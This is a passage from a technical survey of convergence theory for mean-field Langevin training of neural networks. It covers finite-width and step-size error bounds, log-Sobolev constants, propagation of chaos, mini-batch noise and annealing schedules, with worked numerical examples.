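Since c does not depend on τ, the local rate 2τc falls only in proportion to the temperature, not exponentially in 1/τ. This holds for a fixed training set, and c may still be tiny when there are many training examples. The local rate also does not shorten the time a network may need to get near p*.

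### What the limiting network has learned

Convergence to p* would matter little if entropy kept the neurons close to their random start. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) examines p* for targets that depend on only a few hidden directions of the input. The inputs are Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, and each neuron's hidden weights lie on a sphere. A single-index target depends on one projection of the input, and a multi-index target depends on M projections.

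They prove that at low temperature, with high probability, the neurons in p* gather near the hidden directions in one cluster per direction, so the directions can be read off from the cluster centres. The neurons concentrate even though the entropy regularisation favours an even spread over the sphere. This concentration appears in a sharp transition at a temperature of about one in their normalisation. For a single-index target, symmetry can leave the sign of the direction undetermined, and the neurons then gather around both opposite points.

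The clusters improve predictions on new data. Up to logarithms, the prediction error with n examples is of order d/n for single-index targets and Md/n for multi-index ones, which matches the best that any method can achieve. For d = 100, M = 5 and n = 100,000, the second expression is 0.005. The network reaches these orders without being given the directions in advance. A kernel-regime theorem cannot cover this process, because it requires the collection of features to stay almost fixed.

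Shang and colleagues show where training ends, but the available convergence rates may be very slow at the low temperatures their result covers. If the density of neurons between two clusters is very low, the Poincaré constant of p* is small, which can be shown using a function that equals −1 on one cluster and +1 on the other. Neurons then rarely move between clusters. Training could still be fast if each cluster received the right share of neurons early on, but a log-Sobolev or Poincaré bound would still give a slow rate because it covers all starting distributions.

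## Errors added by finite width and finite steps

The exponential rate 2τρ for mean-field Langevin training holds for an infinitely wide network whose weights move continuously. A real run has m neurons and takes steps of size η. The m neurons are a random sample, so the network's output fluctuates around that of the limiting distribution. Each step also uses a gradient computed at its start, which becomes inaccurate as the weights move. Both effects persist as long as the noise does, and both raise the lowest error that training can reach.

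The toy network of single-number neurons, which has one label y, separates the two effects. A direct calculation, not taken from the literature, gives its expected loss with m neurons after a long run:

E[L] = τ²y²/(2(1 + τ)²) + [τ/(2m(1 + τ))] · 1/(1 − η(1 + τ)/2).

The first term is the bias that remains at infinite width. The second term comes from having only m neurons, and its last factor comes from the finite steps. For y = 1, τ = 0.1, m = 100 and η = 0.1, the bias is 0.0041, finite width adds 0.00045, and the finite steps add another 0.00003.

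### The free energy of m neurons

Nonlinear networks have no such formula, so the theorems bound a free energy instead. Let P be the joint distribution of all m neurons, and define

F_m(P) = E_P[L + (γ/2m) Σⱼ‖wⱼ‖²] + (τ/m) ∫ P log P.

Nitanda (2024), in *Improved Particle Approximation Error for Mean Field Neural Networks*, proves an identity for its excess over the infinite-width minimum F(p*). For squared loss it reads

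F_m(P) − F(p*) = (1/2n) E‖f − f(p*)‖² + (τ/m) KL(P‖p*ᵐ),

where p*ᵐ is the distribution of m independent draws from p*. The first term measures the error in the outputs, and the second measures how far the neurons are from being independent draws. By the triangle inequality,

√E[L] ≤ √L(p*) + √(F_m(P) − F(p*)).

Any error that stays in F_m therefore adds to the floor of the training loss.

### The width term

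Whole-network Langevin dynamics settles at the minimiser of F_m. The minimum cannot exceed the value of F_m at p*ᵐ. Independent draws have the same average penalty and the same entropy per neuron as p*, so only the loss differs, by half the variance of the output. If one neuron's contribution has mean square at most B² under p*, then

0 ≤ min F_m − F(p*) ≤ B²/(2m).

With B = 1, 50 neurons keep this term at 0.01. The bound contains neither the temperature τ nor a log-Sobolev constant ρ. *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics* (Chen, Ren and Wang, 2022) gave an earlier bound of order τ/(ρm) when ρ is small. For τ = 0.1 and weight decay γ = 0.02, the Holley–Stroock estimate of ρ is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Under the earlier bound, it would then take about 2 × 10¹⁰ neurons to keep the term at 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

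### Why the error stopped growing with time

The 2018 and 2019 bounds come from pairing each neuron with a partner that follows the infinite-width equation and tracking the distance between them. The resulting inequality has the form du/dt ≤ Cu + b, where u measures this distance, and it allows u to grow like e^(Ct).

Chen, Ren and Wang compare free energies instead. Two noisy networks can have the same distribution even when their individual neurons are very different, so the comparison still works when partners separate. To show that F_m falls, they hold every neuron fixed except one. That neuron moves in almost the potential that defines the proximal Gibbs distribution, because one neuron among m changes the residuals by only about 1/m. The single-neuron log-Sobolev inequality therefore applies to each neuron in turn, with an error of order 1/m. This gives an inequality of the form du/dt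 ≤ −au + b, so u never exceeds the larger of its starting value and b/a.

Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda (2023), in *Convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, extended this argument to discrete steps and inexact gradients. Their guaranteed rate, τρ/2 per unit of training time, is a quarter of the infinite-width rate and does not depend on m.

*Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games* (Arnese and Lacker, 2026) gives the sharp rate at which neurons become independent. This rate holds uniformly in time only if the objective is strongly displacement convex, meaning strongly convex along paths that transport the neurons. A two-layer network's loss is convex in a different sense, along mixtures of distributions.

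### The step term

Within each step, the algorithm keeps the drift computed from the old weights, whereas Langevin dynamics updates it continuously. Suppose the data exert a force of at most M₁ on each neuron, and this force changes by at most M₂ per unit of distance. During a step, a neuron moves a mean squared distance of order η²M₁² + ητD, so the squared error in the force is of order M₂²η(ηM₁² + τD). This error adds a constant term to the free-energy inequality, and dividing that term by the convergence rate gives its contribution to the accuracy floor.

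Nitanda's theorem makes the constants explicit. Let ρ_m be the log-Sobolev constant of the whole network's Gibbs distribution and Δ₀ the initial excess of F_m over its minimum. For ηγ < 1, after k steps,

F_m − F(p*) ≤ B²/(2m) + δ/(2ρ_mτ) + exp(−ρ_mτηk) Δ₀,

with

δ = 16η(M₂² + γ²/4)(ηM₁² + τD) + 16η²γ²(M₂² + γ²/4)(s₀ + M₁²/γ² + 2τD/γ),

where s₀ is the mean squared length of a neuron's parameters at the start. For small steps, the step term is proportional to η/ρ_m. The explicit τ cancels, but ρ_m can fall exponentially as the temperature drops.

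### A log-Sobolev constant that does not worsen with width

Nitanda's theorem would be of little use if ρ_m shrank as the network widened. The Holley–Stroock estimate of ρ_m does shrink with width. For a loss between 0 and 2, it contains the factor exp(−2m/τ), which is e⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ for 200 neurons at τ = 0.1.

Chewi, Nitanda and Zhang (2024), in *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality*, prove a bound that does not contain m. Let a be the largest change in a neuron's output per unit change in its parameters, and let b bound the residuals. For squared loss and some constant C,

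1/ρ_m ≤ C (τ/γ) exp(C[a²/γ + a²b²/(γτ) + a⁶b⁴/(γ³τ²)]).

Chewi and colleagues construct a map that turns a standard Gaussian into the network's Gibbs distribution without stretching any distance by more than a fixed factor. The Gibbs distribution therefore inherits the Gaussian's log-Sobolev inequality, weakened by the square of that factor. The stretching depends on the covariances of certain modified versions of the Gibbs distribution. If the neurons were independent, these covariances would not depend on m, and a propagation-of-chaos bound shows that the neurons are close enough to independent. An earlier version of the proof used a propagation-of-chaos bound that already contained an exponentially bad constant, so the final constant was an exponential of an exponential. Chewi and colleagues removed one of the two exponentials by adapting Nitanda's bound instead.

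The theorem also covers ReLU neurons with fixed output weights, because it does not need smooth features. Its constant is independent of width but can still be tiny. At γ = 0.02, τ = 0.1 and a = b = 1, the last term in the exponent is 12.5 million, while the exponent in the single-neuron estimate is 20. Chewi and colleagues report that Wang proved a comparable inequality at the same time, with generally better constants. In Wang's result, 1/ρ_m is roughly of order D/ρ³ for a very wide network with small ρ.

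Nitanda, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, have a bound with both improvements, as Chen, Kanagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Thinned Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, restate it. The width term is a constant over m, and the rate uses the explicit estimate

ρ_m ≥ (γ/2τ) exp(−C√D/(γτ)).

Nitanda, Lee and colleagues apply their result to model ensembles. If the neurons of each trained network are nearly independent draws from p*, averaging several networks should work much like training one wider network.

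The bounds for full gradients compare as follows, up to constants that do not depend on m or η:

| Work | Width term | Step term | Constant that sets the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and colleagues | (1 + τ/ρ)/m | η/ρ + η²/(τρ) | ρ, for one neuron |
| Nitanda | B²/(2m) | η/ρ_m + η²/(τρ_m) | ρ_m, for the whole network |
| Nitanda, Lee and colleagues | 1/m | η/ρ_m at fixed τ | ρ_m, with an explicit bound free of m |

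### An error budget

In this example, each neuron computes tanh(w·x) with ten weights, inputs have length at most 1, and labels are ±1. Each neuron's output lies between −1 and 1, so B = 1. The residuals are at most 2, which gives M₁ = 2 and M₂ = 1.54. With τ = 0.1 and γ = 2, weight decay is strong enough to make the energy of the whole network convex, and the Bakry–Émery criterion gives ρ_mτ ≥ 0.46 at every width. The neurons start from the Gaussian that noise and weight decay would maintain without data, so s₀ = 0.5 and Δ₀ is at most about 0.5.

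Suppose the target is an excess free energy of 0.01. These calculations apply Nitanda's theorem:

| Source of error | Share of the target | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Finite width | 0.0025 | 200 neurons |
| Finite steps | 0.005 | η = 0.000085 |
| Unfinished convergence | 0.0025 | 135,000 steps |

The strong penalty limits what the network can learn. With a single training example, the limiting output for a label of 1 is only about 0.29, and the limiting loss L(p*) is 0.25, half its initial value. The triangle inequality bounds the finite network's expected loss by 0.36. Guaranteeing a loss within 0.01 of the limit by this inequality would require an excess of about 0.0001, and therefore around 100 times as many neurons.

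Weaker weight decay requires much smaller steps and many more of them. With γ = 0.02, if ρ_m were as large as the single-neuron estimate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, the width requirement would still be 200, but the step size would fall to 10⁻¹⁴ and the number of steps would rise to 10²⁵. The required η is proportional to ρ_m, and the number of steps to 1/ρ_m². Nitanda acknowledges this limitation and suggests that it may be unavoidable for general non-convex problems.

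The toy network suggests that the step size in the first budget is much smaller than it needs to be. Even at η = 0.1, the network's step error is only a few per cent of its width error. The theorem has to allow for every step adding a new error in the same direction, whereas steps in the toy network only slightly enlarge random fluctuations.

### Mini-batches inside Langevin training

Computing each gradient from S random examples adds a third error. If M₁ also bounds the force from any single example, the basic estimate of Suzuki and colleagues adds

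4M₁²/(ρτS)

to the floor. This term does not shrink with the step size. In the strongly regularised example it is 0.005 only for batches of about 7,000 examples, so a smaller data set would do better with full gradients.

The estimate doesn't account for the partial cancellation of errors from successive batches. Suzuki and colleagues include this cancellation under an extra assumption on second derivatives. The required batch size is then multiplied by a factor of order η + √(ητ), which is about 0.003 in the example, ignoring constants. The proof is delicate because the random batch affects both the gradient error and the weights at the end of the step, so the two are correlated.

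With variance reduction, the batch error goes to zero as η does, even without the extra assumption. At regular intervals, the algorithm computes the full gradient and stores the current weights as an anchor. In between, it computes each mini-batch gradient twice, at the current weights and at the anchor, and uses the difference to correct the stored full gradient. The weights move little between anchors, so the difference has low variance. Suzuki and colleagues find that, for n examples, this reduces the total number of gradient evaluations by a factor of order √n compared with using full gradients. For a million examples, the factor is about 1,000, ignoring constants.

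### Thinning the interactions

In these algorithms, each of the m neurons interacts with every other, which can take m² operations per step. The thinned method of Chen, Kanagawa and colleagues selects about √m representative neurons at each step and uses them to compute all the interactions. For 10,000 neurons, this reduces the number of operations per step from 10⁸ to 10⁶.

The choice of representatives matters. Averages over √m randomly chosen neurons differ from the full averages by about m^(−1/4). Kernel thinning, a fast selection algorithm, reduces this to about m^(−1/2), up to logarithms, for functions that are smooth in the sense of a chosen kernel. The bound on (τ/m)KL(P‖p*ᵐ) then gains one extra term, of order (log m)³/(ρ_mm). At fixed ρ_m, a target error ε requires the following cost per step, up to logarithms:

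| Method | Neurons | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| All interactions | 1/ε | 1/ε² |
| Random representatives | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ |
| Kernel thinning | 1/ε | 1/ε^(3/2) |

The extra term makes the width requirement depend on the log-Sobolev constant again, a dependence Nitanda's proof had removed. Chen, Kanagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the number of neurons needed can therefore grow exponentially with the dimension.

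The experiments covered two versions of kernel thinning, with 20 runs per setting. In the first task, a network learned from a teacher network in 12 dimensions. With equal computation, both versions reached a lower test loss than ordinary training, random representatives and random batches of neurons. In the second task, particles approximated a mixture of Gaussians. One version again did better than ordinary training, but the other did worse. In the third task, fitting a predator–prey model, both versions did better at equal running time.

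The first two comparisons use the formulas m² and m^(3/2) for the amount of computation, not measured running times. For an ordinary two-layer network, m² overstates the computation needed. One pass through the network computes residuals that all neurons can share, so a step on n examples takes on the order of nm operations. Thinning would speed up that pass but not the gradient calculation for each neuron. It saves the most computation where particles interact in pairs, as in the second task.

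### Wide networks without noise

Without noise, no log-Sobolev inequality pulls the finite network back towards its limit. The proofs return to pairs of neurons and study more closely how the gap between partners evolves. Write zᵢ for the gap at neuron i. To first order,

dzᵢ/dt = Aᵢzᵢ − (1/m) Σⱼ Cᵢⱼzⱼ + eᵢ.

The matrix Aᵢ describes the local landscape and amplifies the gap where that landscape is not convex. The interaction matrices Cᵢⱼ reduce the total squared gap, and eᵢ is a sampling error of order 1/√m. The older proofs replaced all these matrices with their worst-case sizes, which produced the factor e^(Ct).

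Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, obtain an error that grows only polynomially with time, up to the moment T when the network has learned its target. The target is itself a network with finitely many neurons, and all weight vectors have length 1. Besides smoothness conditions, they make three main assumptions:

- **Stability.** A small displacement of one neuron grows at most polynomially with T and the dimension, and its average effect on neurons still far from the target is at most of order 1/T.
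- **Local strong convexity.** A neuron close to a target neuron feels a restoring force, whose strength may fade in proportion to the root of the loss.
- **Symmetry.** Rotations that leave the problem unchanged can carry any target neuron to any other.

The average condition rules out cases where each neuron moderately amplifies an error and passes it on, making the total error grow exponentially. Glasgow and colleagues do not believe all their conditions are necessary.

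The conditions have been verified for targets that depend on one direction of a Gaussian input in d dimensions, when the target's lowest-order component has degree k ≥ 4. The theorem requires d^(13k) neurons and d^(11k) examples. With k = 4 and d = 10, that is 10⁵² neurons, so the bound improves on exponential growth but still requires an impractical width.

Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, replace the conditions near the target with one on how fast the infinite-width network's excess loss falls. They require ∫√Lₜ dt to be finite, where Lₜ is the excess loss at time t. The local matrices Aᵢ are never larger than a constant times √Lₜ, so the total amplification over all time is at most the exponential of a constant times this integral.

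This still leaves the sampling error, which never stops pushing. A single direction shows why the network's output can stay accurate anyway. Let the interaction have strength h, and let the error be ε√h:

dz/dt = −hz + ε√h, so z(t) = (ε/√h)(1 − e^(−ht)).

In a nearly flat direction, h is tiny and the gap z in the weights can become very large, but the squared output error, hz², never exceeds ε². The theorem therefore bounds the difference between the outputs but does not guarantee that the weights stay close.

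The first-order equation is accurate enough only until a time of about m^(1/6). From then on, Glasgow and Bruna use the fact that neither network's loss can rise. If Lₜ falls at least as fast as t^(−c) with c > 2, and the integral is at most of order log d, the squared output error is bounded for all time by

a polynomial in d times m^(−min(1, c/6)).

Cutting this bound tenfold takes 100 times as many neurons at c = 3, but only ten times as many at c = 6 or more. The errors from finite steps and finite samples have similar polynomial bounds. In several synthetic experiments, the loss fell fast enough when the target distribution was smooth enough.

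If Lₜ decays exponentially, the integral is finite but can still be large. For Lₜ = e^(−at), it equals 2/a, which is 200 when a = 0.01, and the bound on the amplification grows exponentially with the integral. The condition also excludes constant injected noise, which would keep Lₜ above a positive floor and make the integral infinite.

### Why the 2020 kernel-type theorem does not follow

These bounds do not extend the 2020 theorem of Chen, Cao and colleagues to finite width, because that theorem requires a very large output scaling α and the constants in the bounds depend on α.

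Each neuron contributes αuh(θ, x), so B² grows like α² and the width term is of order α²/(2m). If uh has mean square 1, reducing the width term to 0.01 in the earlier example, where α was 7.1 × 10⁷, requires 2.5 × 10¹⁷ neurons. Under the usual kernel scaling α = √m, the bound stays at ½ however many neurons are added.

The convergence rate worsens much more. When the output weights are trained, noise and weight decay are both set to τ = 0.1, and the other constants are 1, the log-Sobolev estimate of the rate contains the factor exp(−α²/(2τ²)), which is exp(−2.5 × 10¹⁷) here. The kernel argument instead gives a rate that increases with α². The finite-width theorems also assume a bounded force on each neuron, so they don't cover freely trained output weights.

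These obstacles may lie in the proofs and not in the networks. With output scaling α, the toy network has an exact width error of

min F_m − F(p*) = (τ/2m) log(1 + α²/τ).

Direct calculation gives an error of 0.00006 at α = √m, τ = 0.1 and 10,000 neurons, while the general argument gives 0.5. The two differ because the general argument compares the neurons with independent draws, and so ignores the interaction between neurons, which suppresses the output's fluctuations.

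The log-Sobolev estimate is similarly pessimistic because it has to cover every arrangement of neurons, including those with large residuals. Near p* the residuals are of order 1/α², so the data term in the Gibbs exponent is of order 1/α. The distribution there is almost the initial Gaussian, whose log-Sobolev constant is 1. A finite-width version of the 2020 theorem would have to show that training stays in the region where these better constants apply.

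## When the noise fades: mini-batch noise, switched-off noise and annealing

The floors in the preceding theorems come from noise that does not weaken during training. A floor can fall to zero if the noise fades as the loss falls, or if the programmer switches it off or gradually lowers its temperature. Mini-batch noise fades on its own when the network can fit every example, as in the one-dimensional problem with noise proportional to the error. For a network, one must also show that the kernel stays positive while the noise is still strong.

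### An equation for mini-batch noise

*Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (Oberweis and Cayci, 2025) analyses a continuous-time model of mini-batch training. Its equation contains no injected noise, despite "Langevin" in the title. The network's output is f = κg(w), where κ is a fixed scale and g is zero at the start of training. For the two-layer network κ = α/√m, so κ = 1 already gives the kernel scaling α = √m.

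Let J be the matrix of gradients of g on the training examples. For squared loss and one random example per step, the equation is

dw = −(1/(κn)) Jᵀr dt + (√η/κ) C(w)^(1/2) dB,

where C(w) is the covariance of the vectors rᵢ∇g(xᵢ) over the examples. One step of size η takes η units of time, and the factors 1/κ keep the fitting time independent of κ. Oberweis and Cayci define C without the factor ∇g(xᵢ), but their equation needs it. Restoring it changes the constants in their estimates and leaves the argument intact.

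If no gradient ∇g(xᵢ) is longer than B, the total variance tr C is at most 2B²L, so the noise fades in proportion to the loss. While it lasts, it still raises the loss wherever the loss curves upwards. Oberweis and Cayci therefore add a noise-curvature assumption. Within a ball around the starting weights,

η tr(C∇²L) ≤ 2κ²(Λ/n)L,

where Λ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ in that ball. Under this condition, the noise raises the loss at no more than half the rate at which descent is guaranteed to lower it.

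Oberweis and Cayci describe the assumption as automatic for sufficiently over-parameterised networks, but their proof also requires a small step size. Both sides of the inequality grow like κ², so a larger output scale does not help satisfy it. For a linear model, a direct calculation shows that η ≤ Λ/(B²k_max) is sufficient, where k_max is the largest eigenvalue of JJᵀ. Under this condition, a badly conditioned kernel requires small steps.

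The argument also requires an exact fit. The printed assumption divides by the loss, but the proof divides by the excess of the loss over its minimum. These agree only when the minimum is zero, the only case the paper verifies for networks. If two examples conflict, some mini-batch noise remains at the minimum, where the excess loss is zero, so the condition fails.

### Following the logarithm of the loss

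Because the noise scales with the loss, its effect is easiest to follow on the logarithm. Itô's formula gives

d log L = −(1/(n²L)) rᵀJJᵀr dt + (η/(2κ²L)) tr(C∇²L) dt + dM − ½ d⟨M⟩.

The first term is the usual descent and is at most −2Λ/n per unit of time. The second is at most Λ/n by the noise-curvature assumption. M is a random process with no drift, and ⟨M⟩ is its accumulated variance. The final term, −½ d⟨M⟩, comes from the curvature of the logarithm.

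Integrating and taking exponentials yields, for as long as the weights stay in the ball,

L(t) ≤ L(0) exp(−Λt/n) · exp(M(t) − ½⟨M⟩(t)).

The random factor on the right has mean at most 1, so the expected loss, counting only runs that have not yet left the ball, is at most L(0) exp(−Λt/n). This is linear convergence at half the noiseless rate, with no accuracy floor. Oberweis and Cayci prove it for any smooth loss that is strongly convex in the network's outputs.

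Working with the logarithm also bounds the loss in single runs. The random factor is a non-negative process whose expected value never rises, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With at least 99% probability, the loss therefore stays below 100 L(0) exp(−Λt/n) until the weights leave the ball.

### The chance of leaving the ball

Suppose the smallest singular value of J starts at 2λ and J changes by at most b per unit of distance. Within a ball of radius λ/b the singular value stays above λ, so one can take Λ = λ². The proof then has to show that the weights rarely leave this ball.

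The expected distance travelled has one part from descent and one from noise. Both contain the factor 1/κ, and both shrink as the loss falls, so their totals over all time are finite. If s bounds the largest singular value of J, the expected distance is at most

(√(2nL(0))/κ) (2s/λ² + √η B/λ).

Dividing by the radius gives a bound of order 1/κ on the probability of ever leaving. The bound printed in Oberweis and Cayci lacks the first factor of 2 because of an error in an exponent, but its order is correct.

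They increase κ at a fixed width, but their own smoothness estimate shows that width also helps. For a two-layer tanh network with trained hidden weights, b shrinks like 1/√m and the radius grows like √m. The exit probability is then of order 1/(κ√m), which is 1/α in the mean-field scaling.

An example shows how large the constants are. Suppose there are 100 inputs of length 1, with labels ±1, output weights ±1, λ = 0.25, s = 5 and B = 1. The linear-model condition allows steps of up to 0.0025, and reducing the bound on the loss by a factor of a million takes about nine million such steps. The exit probability is at most about 49,000/α, so guaranteeing that it is no more than 1% requires an α of about 4.9 million, or 2.4 × 10¹³ neurons at κ = 1.

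For runs that never leave the ball, the loss tends to zero. An average over all runs must also include the others, and Oberweis and Cayci state that the expected excess loss is at most

exp(−Λt/n) + O(κ^(−1/q)) for every q > 1.

The second term differs from the floors caused by injected noise. It allows for a few runs that may go wrong, and an ordinary run does not settle at that level. The theorem gives no guarantee for a run once it leaves the ball, but such a run may still train well.

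The proof of this averaged bound has a gap. It uses the noise-curvature assumption after the weights have left the ball, where the assumption is not guaranteed to hold, and it replaces a power of the random factor with a constant times that factor. If runs stop when they leave the ball, a smaller step size fixes the proof, because higher moments of the loss then cannot grow before exit and Hölder's inequality gives the stated order. If runs continue after leaving, the argument does not bound the expected loss. The gap does not affect the exponential bound before exit or the exit probability of order 1/κ.

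For deep networks, Oberweis and Cayci replace the ball with a separate limit on the movement of each layer, taken from the noiseless theory. They do not state how the required width depends on the number of examples. They also find that the outputs of the network and its linearisation approach each other exponentially. This result is weaker than it sounds, because it follows from both models fitting the same labels and does not show that their outputs stay close during training.

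### Experiments at four output scales

Oberweis and Cayci simulated their equation for a 600-neuron tanh network and 800 training examples in 16 dimensions. The labels were the outputs of a single-neuron teacher network plus Gaussian noise. They trained only the hidden weights, with η = 0.01, at κ = 1/8, 8, 32 and 256. These scales correspond to α of roughly 3, 200, 800 and 6,300 in the mean-field convention.

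The loss fell faster at larger κ, and the weights stayed closer to their starting values. At κ = 1/8 the smallest kernel eigenvalue kept decreasing slowly, while at the larger values it seemed to level off above zero. This agrees with the theory, in which the kernel stays stable. However, the paper does not count how often runs leave the ball, so the experiment does not test the 1/κ estimate.

Convergence was slow, which Oberweis and Cayci attribute to the small eigenvalues of the kernel. The paper's reference curve, exp(−λ²t) with λ = 0.01122, takes about 7,900 units of time, or 790,000 simulation steps, to fall by a factor of e.

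### Convergence without a large output scale

The method of applying Itô's formula to the logarithm comes from Lugosi and Nualart (2024), who studied similar state-dependent noise in *Convergence of continuous-time stochastic gradient descent with applications to linear deep neural networks*. A later version also covers nonlinear networks. They assume that the squared gradient is large compared with the loss near the start, rather than relying on a large output scale, and they add their own noise-curvature condition. Their exponential rate also holds only on the event that the weights never leave a given ball.

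These conditions are hard to satisfy with an ordinary network. According to Tsipory and colleagues, the verified cases require an activation that always increases and data that some network fits exactly. They also require an initialization in which one weight matrix and all biases are zero, the hidden weights are non-negative and the remaining layer has large entries. However, the theorem bounds the loss on the whole data distribution, not only on the training set. Oberweis and Cayci use a more ordinary random initialization, but they need a large κ, which keeps the network in the kernel regime.

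Earlier theorems cover the discrete algorithm itself. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2019), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, and Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, proved that mini-batch descent on deep networks converges linearly to zero training loss. Both proofs keep the weights near their starting values and treat the randomness as an error to bound. A 2026 comparison table by Tsipory and colleagues lists the required widths for n training examples as order n²⁴ and n¹⁷, respectively, leaving out logarithms and the dependence on depth and on how well separated the data are. With 1,000 examples, that is roughly 10⁷² and 10⁵¹ neurons per layer.

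The same table lists a width of order n² for full gradients on a deep network with one wide layer. The theorems cover different architectures and use different estimates, so the difference in width does not show that mini-batch noise makes such widths necessary.

### Constant steps on convex losses

For convex losses, the theory of mini-batch descent is much sharper. Many older bounds concern the average of all the weights visited during training, whereas in practice one usually keeps the last ones. For losses whose gradients change by at most M per unit of distance, *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) bounds the expected excess loss after T steps of constant size η < 2/M by an expression of order

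1/(η(2 − Mη)T^(1−Mη/2)) + (η/(2 − Mη)²) T^(Mη/2) σ*²,

up to logarithms, where σ*² is the gradient variance at the optimum. When every example fits exactly, only the first term remains. At η = 1/M it falls like 1/√T, but at the smaller step size 1/(M log T) it falls almost like 1/T. The step size 1/M is of special interest for least squares. If all inputs have the same length, each such step fits the current example exactly, which is a classical method for solving linear equations.

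This theorem covers convex losses. Squared loss is convex in a network's outputs but not in its weights, so the theorem applies to the linear model and is informative about a network only to the extent that the kernel regime makes it nearly linear. With that restriction, it complements the exponential bounds because its bound does not contain the smallest kernel eigenvalue. The exponential bounds become useless when this eigenvalue is close to zero.

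### Switching injected noise off

Injected noise does not fade by itself, so the programmer has to remove it. Tsipory and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can then reach zero loss. They run Langevin dynamics until a preset time t₁, then remove both the noise and the weight decay, which leaves gradient flow. Up to logarithmic factors, t₁ must be at least of order n/(s₂²λ₁m), which is how long the bound on the loss takes to reach its floor L∞.

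Let ν be any number above 2. With λ₁ treated as a constant, the theorem requires L∞ to be at most a small constant times

s₂²m² / [νn²d²s₁⁴ (1/(ds₁²) + κ²/(ms₂²)) (κ²s₁²d/s₂² + √(nm))].

Together with the width and temperature conditions for noisy training, this implies that the loss converges to zero with probability at least

1 − C exp(−cm/(κ₊²βN log N)) − 2/ν.

The exponential term is the chance that the kernel or the weights are in a bad state at t₁. The term 2/ν bounds the chance that the loss at t₁ exceeds νL∞. This bound follows from Markov's inequality, because the expected loss at t₁ is at most 2L∞.

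The proof then starts a classical noiseless argument at t₁ instead of at the random initialization. Let 2λ now be the smallest singular value of the output gradients at t₁, s a bound on the largest, and b the rate at which these gradients change with the weights. Gradient flow stays within a ball of radius λ/b around the weights at t₁ if

L(t₁) ≤ cλ⁶/(nb²s²).

Under this condition, the remaining path is too short for the weights to leave the ball, and the loss decays at rate 2λ²/n. The change-of-measure inequality bounds λ, s and the largest output weight, which determines b. The weights may therefore have moved far from the initialization before t₁, but afterwards they stay close to their values at t₁.

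Under the standard parameterisation, the condition on the floor simplifies to

L∞ ≤ cm^(3/2)/(νn^(5/2)d).

With a width of order n² and β of order n, up to logarithms, the failure probability is of order d/√n, which is small only if d is well below √n. A wider network can lower it. For a failure probability of order 2/ν, the paper's formulas require a width of order (νd)^(2/5)n^(9/5) and β of order (νd)^(2/5)n^(4/5). With 1,000 examples, 64 input dimensions and 2/ν = 1%, that is about 11 million neurons and β = 11,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Reducing 2/ν by a factor of ten requires a network about 2.5 times as wide.

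The requirements are much stricter under the NTK parameterisation. L∞ must be of order 1/(νn²), so β must be of order νn⁴ and the width of order νn⁵. In the same example, that width is 2 × 10¹⁷ neurons.

The result shows that noise and weight decay do not spoil the network for later noiseless training, even after they move its weights beyond the range covered by the classical proofs. It does not show that a noisy first phase makes training easier, since an earlier theorem, which the proof adapts, already establishes that gradient flow from the initialization reaches zero loss at a width of order n^(5/3). Tsipory and colleagues expect the result to extend to deep networks, but this would need a sharper bound on the second derivatives of a deep network at initialization.

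### Lowering the temperature gradually

Annealing lowers the temperature a little at a time. Chizat proves that it works for the infinitely wide mean-field network, under three conditions:

- The log-Sobolev inequality holds at every positive temperature, with a constant of at least C₀exp(−a\*/τ) for some positive a\*.
- The penalised loss G, which excludes the entropy term, has a lower bound.
- The temperature decreases smoothly and eventually equals τₜ = a/log t with a > a\*.

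If the free energy is finite at the start, then for every ε > 0 its distance from the current minimum satisfies

Fₜ(pₜ) − min Fₜ ≤ C t^(−(1 − a\*/a − ε)),

where Fₜ is the free energy at temperature τₜ. The penalised loss satisfies

G(pₜ) − inf G ≤ C′ (log log t)/(log t).

The first bound comes from comparing the rates of convergence and cooling. At temperature a/log t, the guaranteed log-Sobolev constant is of order t^(−a\*/a), so the network approaches the current minimiser at about this rate, up to logarithmic factors. Cooling moves the minimiser at a rate of about 1/t. If a exceeds a\*, convergence is faster than this movement, so the distribution stays close to the minimiser. With a = 2a\*, for example, the gap in free energy falls almost as fast as 1/√t.

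The second bound is much weaker because the minimiser itself approaches the lowest penalised loss slowly. Its entropy bias is of order τ log(1/τ), which becomes (log log t)/(log t) under this schedule. That ratio is 0.12 at t = 10¹² and 0.073 at t = 10²⁴. Annealing removes only the entropy bias. G still contains the weight decay, and if the strength of the decay stays fixed, the training loss generally has a positive limit.

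To halve the temperature, log t must double, so the time must rise from t to t². Chizat's estimate for squared loss gives a\* = 4 when the labels and each neuron's contribution lie between −1 and 1. For a = 5, the schedule runs as follows:

| Temperature τ | Time t |
|---|---|
| 1 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 22,000 |
| 0.25 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| 0.125 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

No general theorem can guarantee convergence under faster cooling. If the penalised loss is linear in the distribution, the neurons do not interact, and each behaves like a single particle in a fixed landscape. At temperature τ, a particle crosses a barrier of height B₀ at a rate of about exp(−B₀/τ), which is t^(−B₀/a) under the logarithmic schedule τ = a/log t. If a < B₀, the expected number of crossings over all time is finite, so a particle in the wrong valley may stay there forever.

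Without barriers, much faster cooling can succeed. If the temperature and the matching weight decay in the toy network of single-number neurons both equal 1/(1 + t), reaching half the temperature takes only about twice as long. At infinite width, the average output then approaches the label with an error of about y/t, so the loss falls like y²/(2t²).

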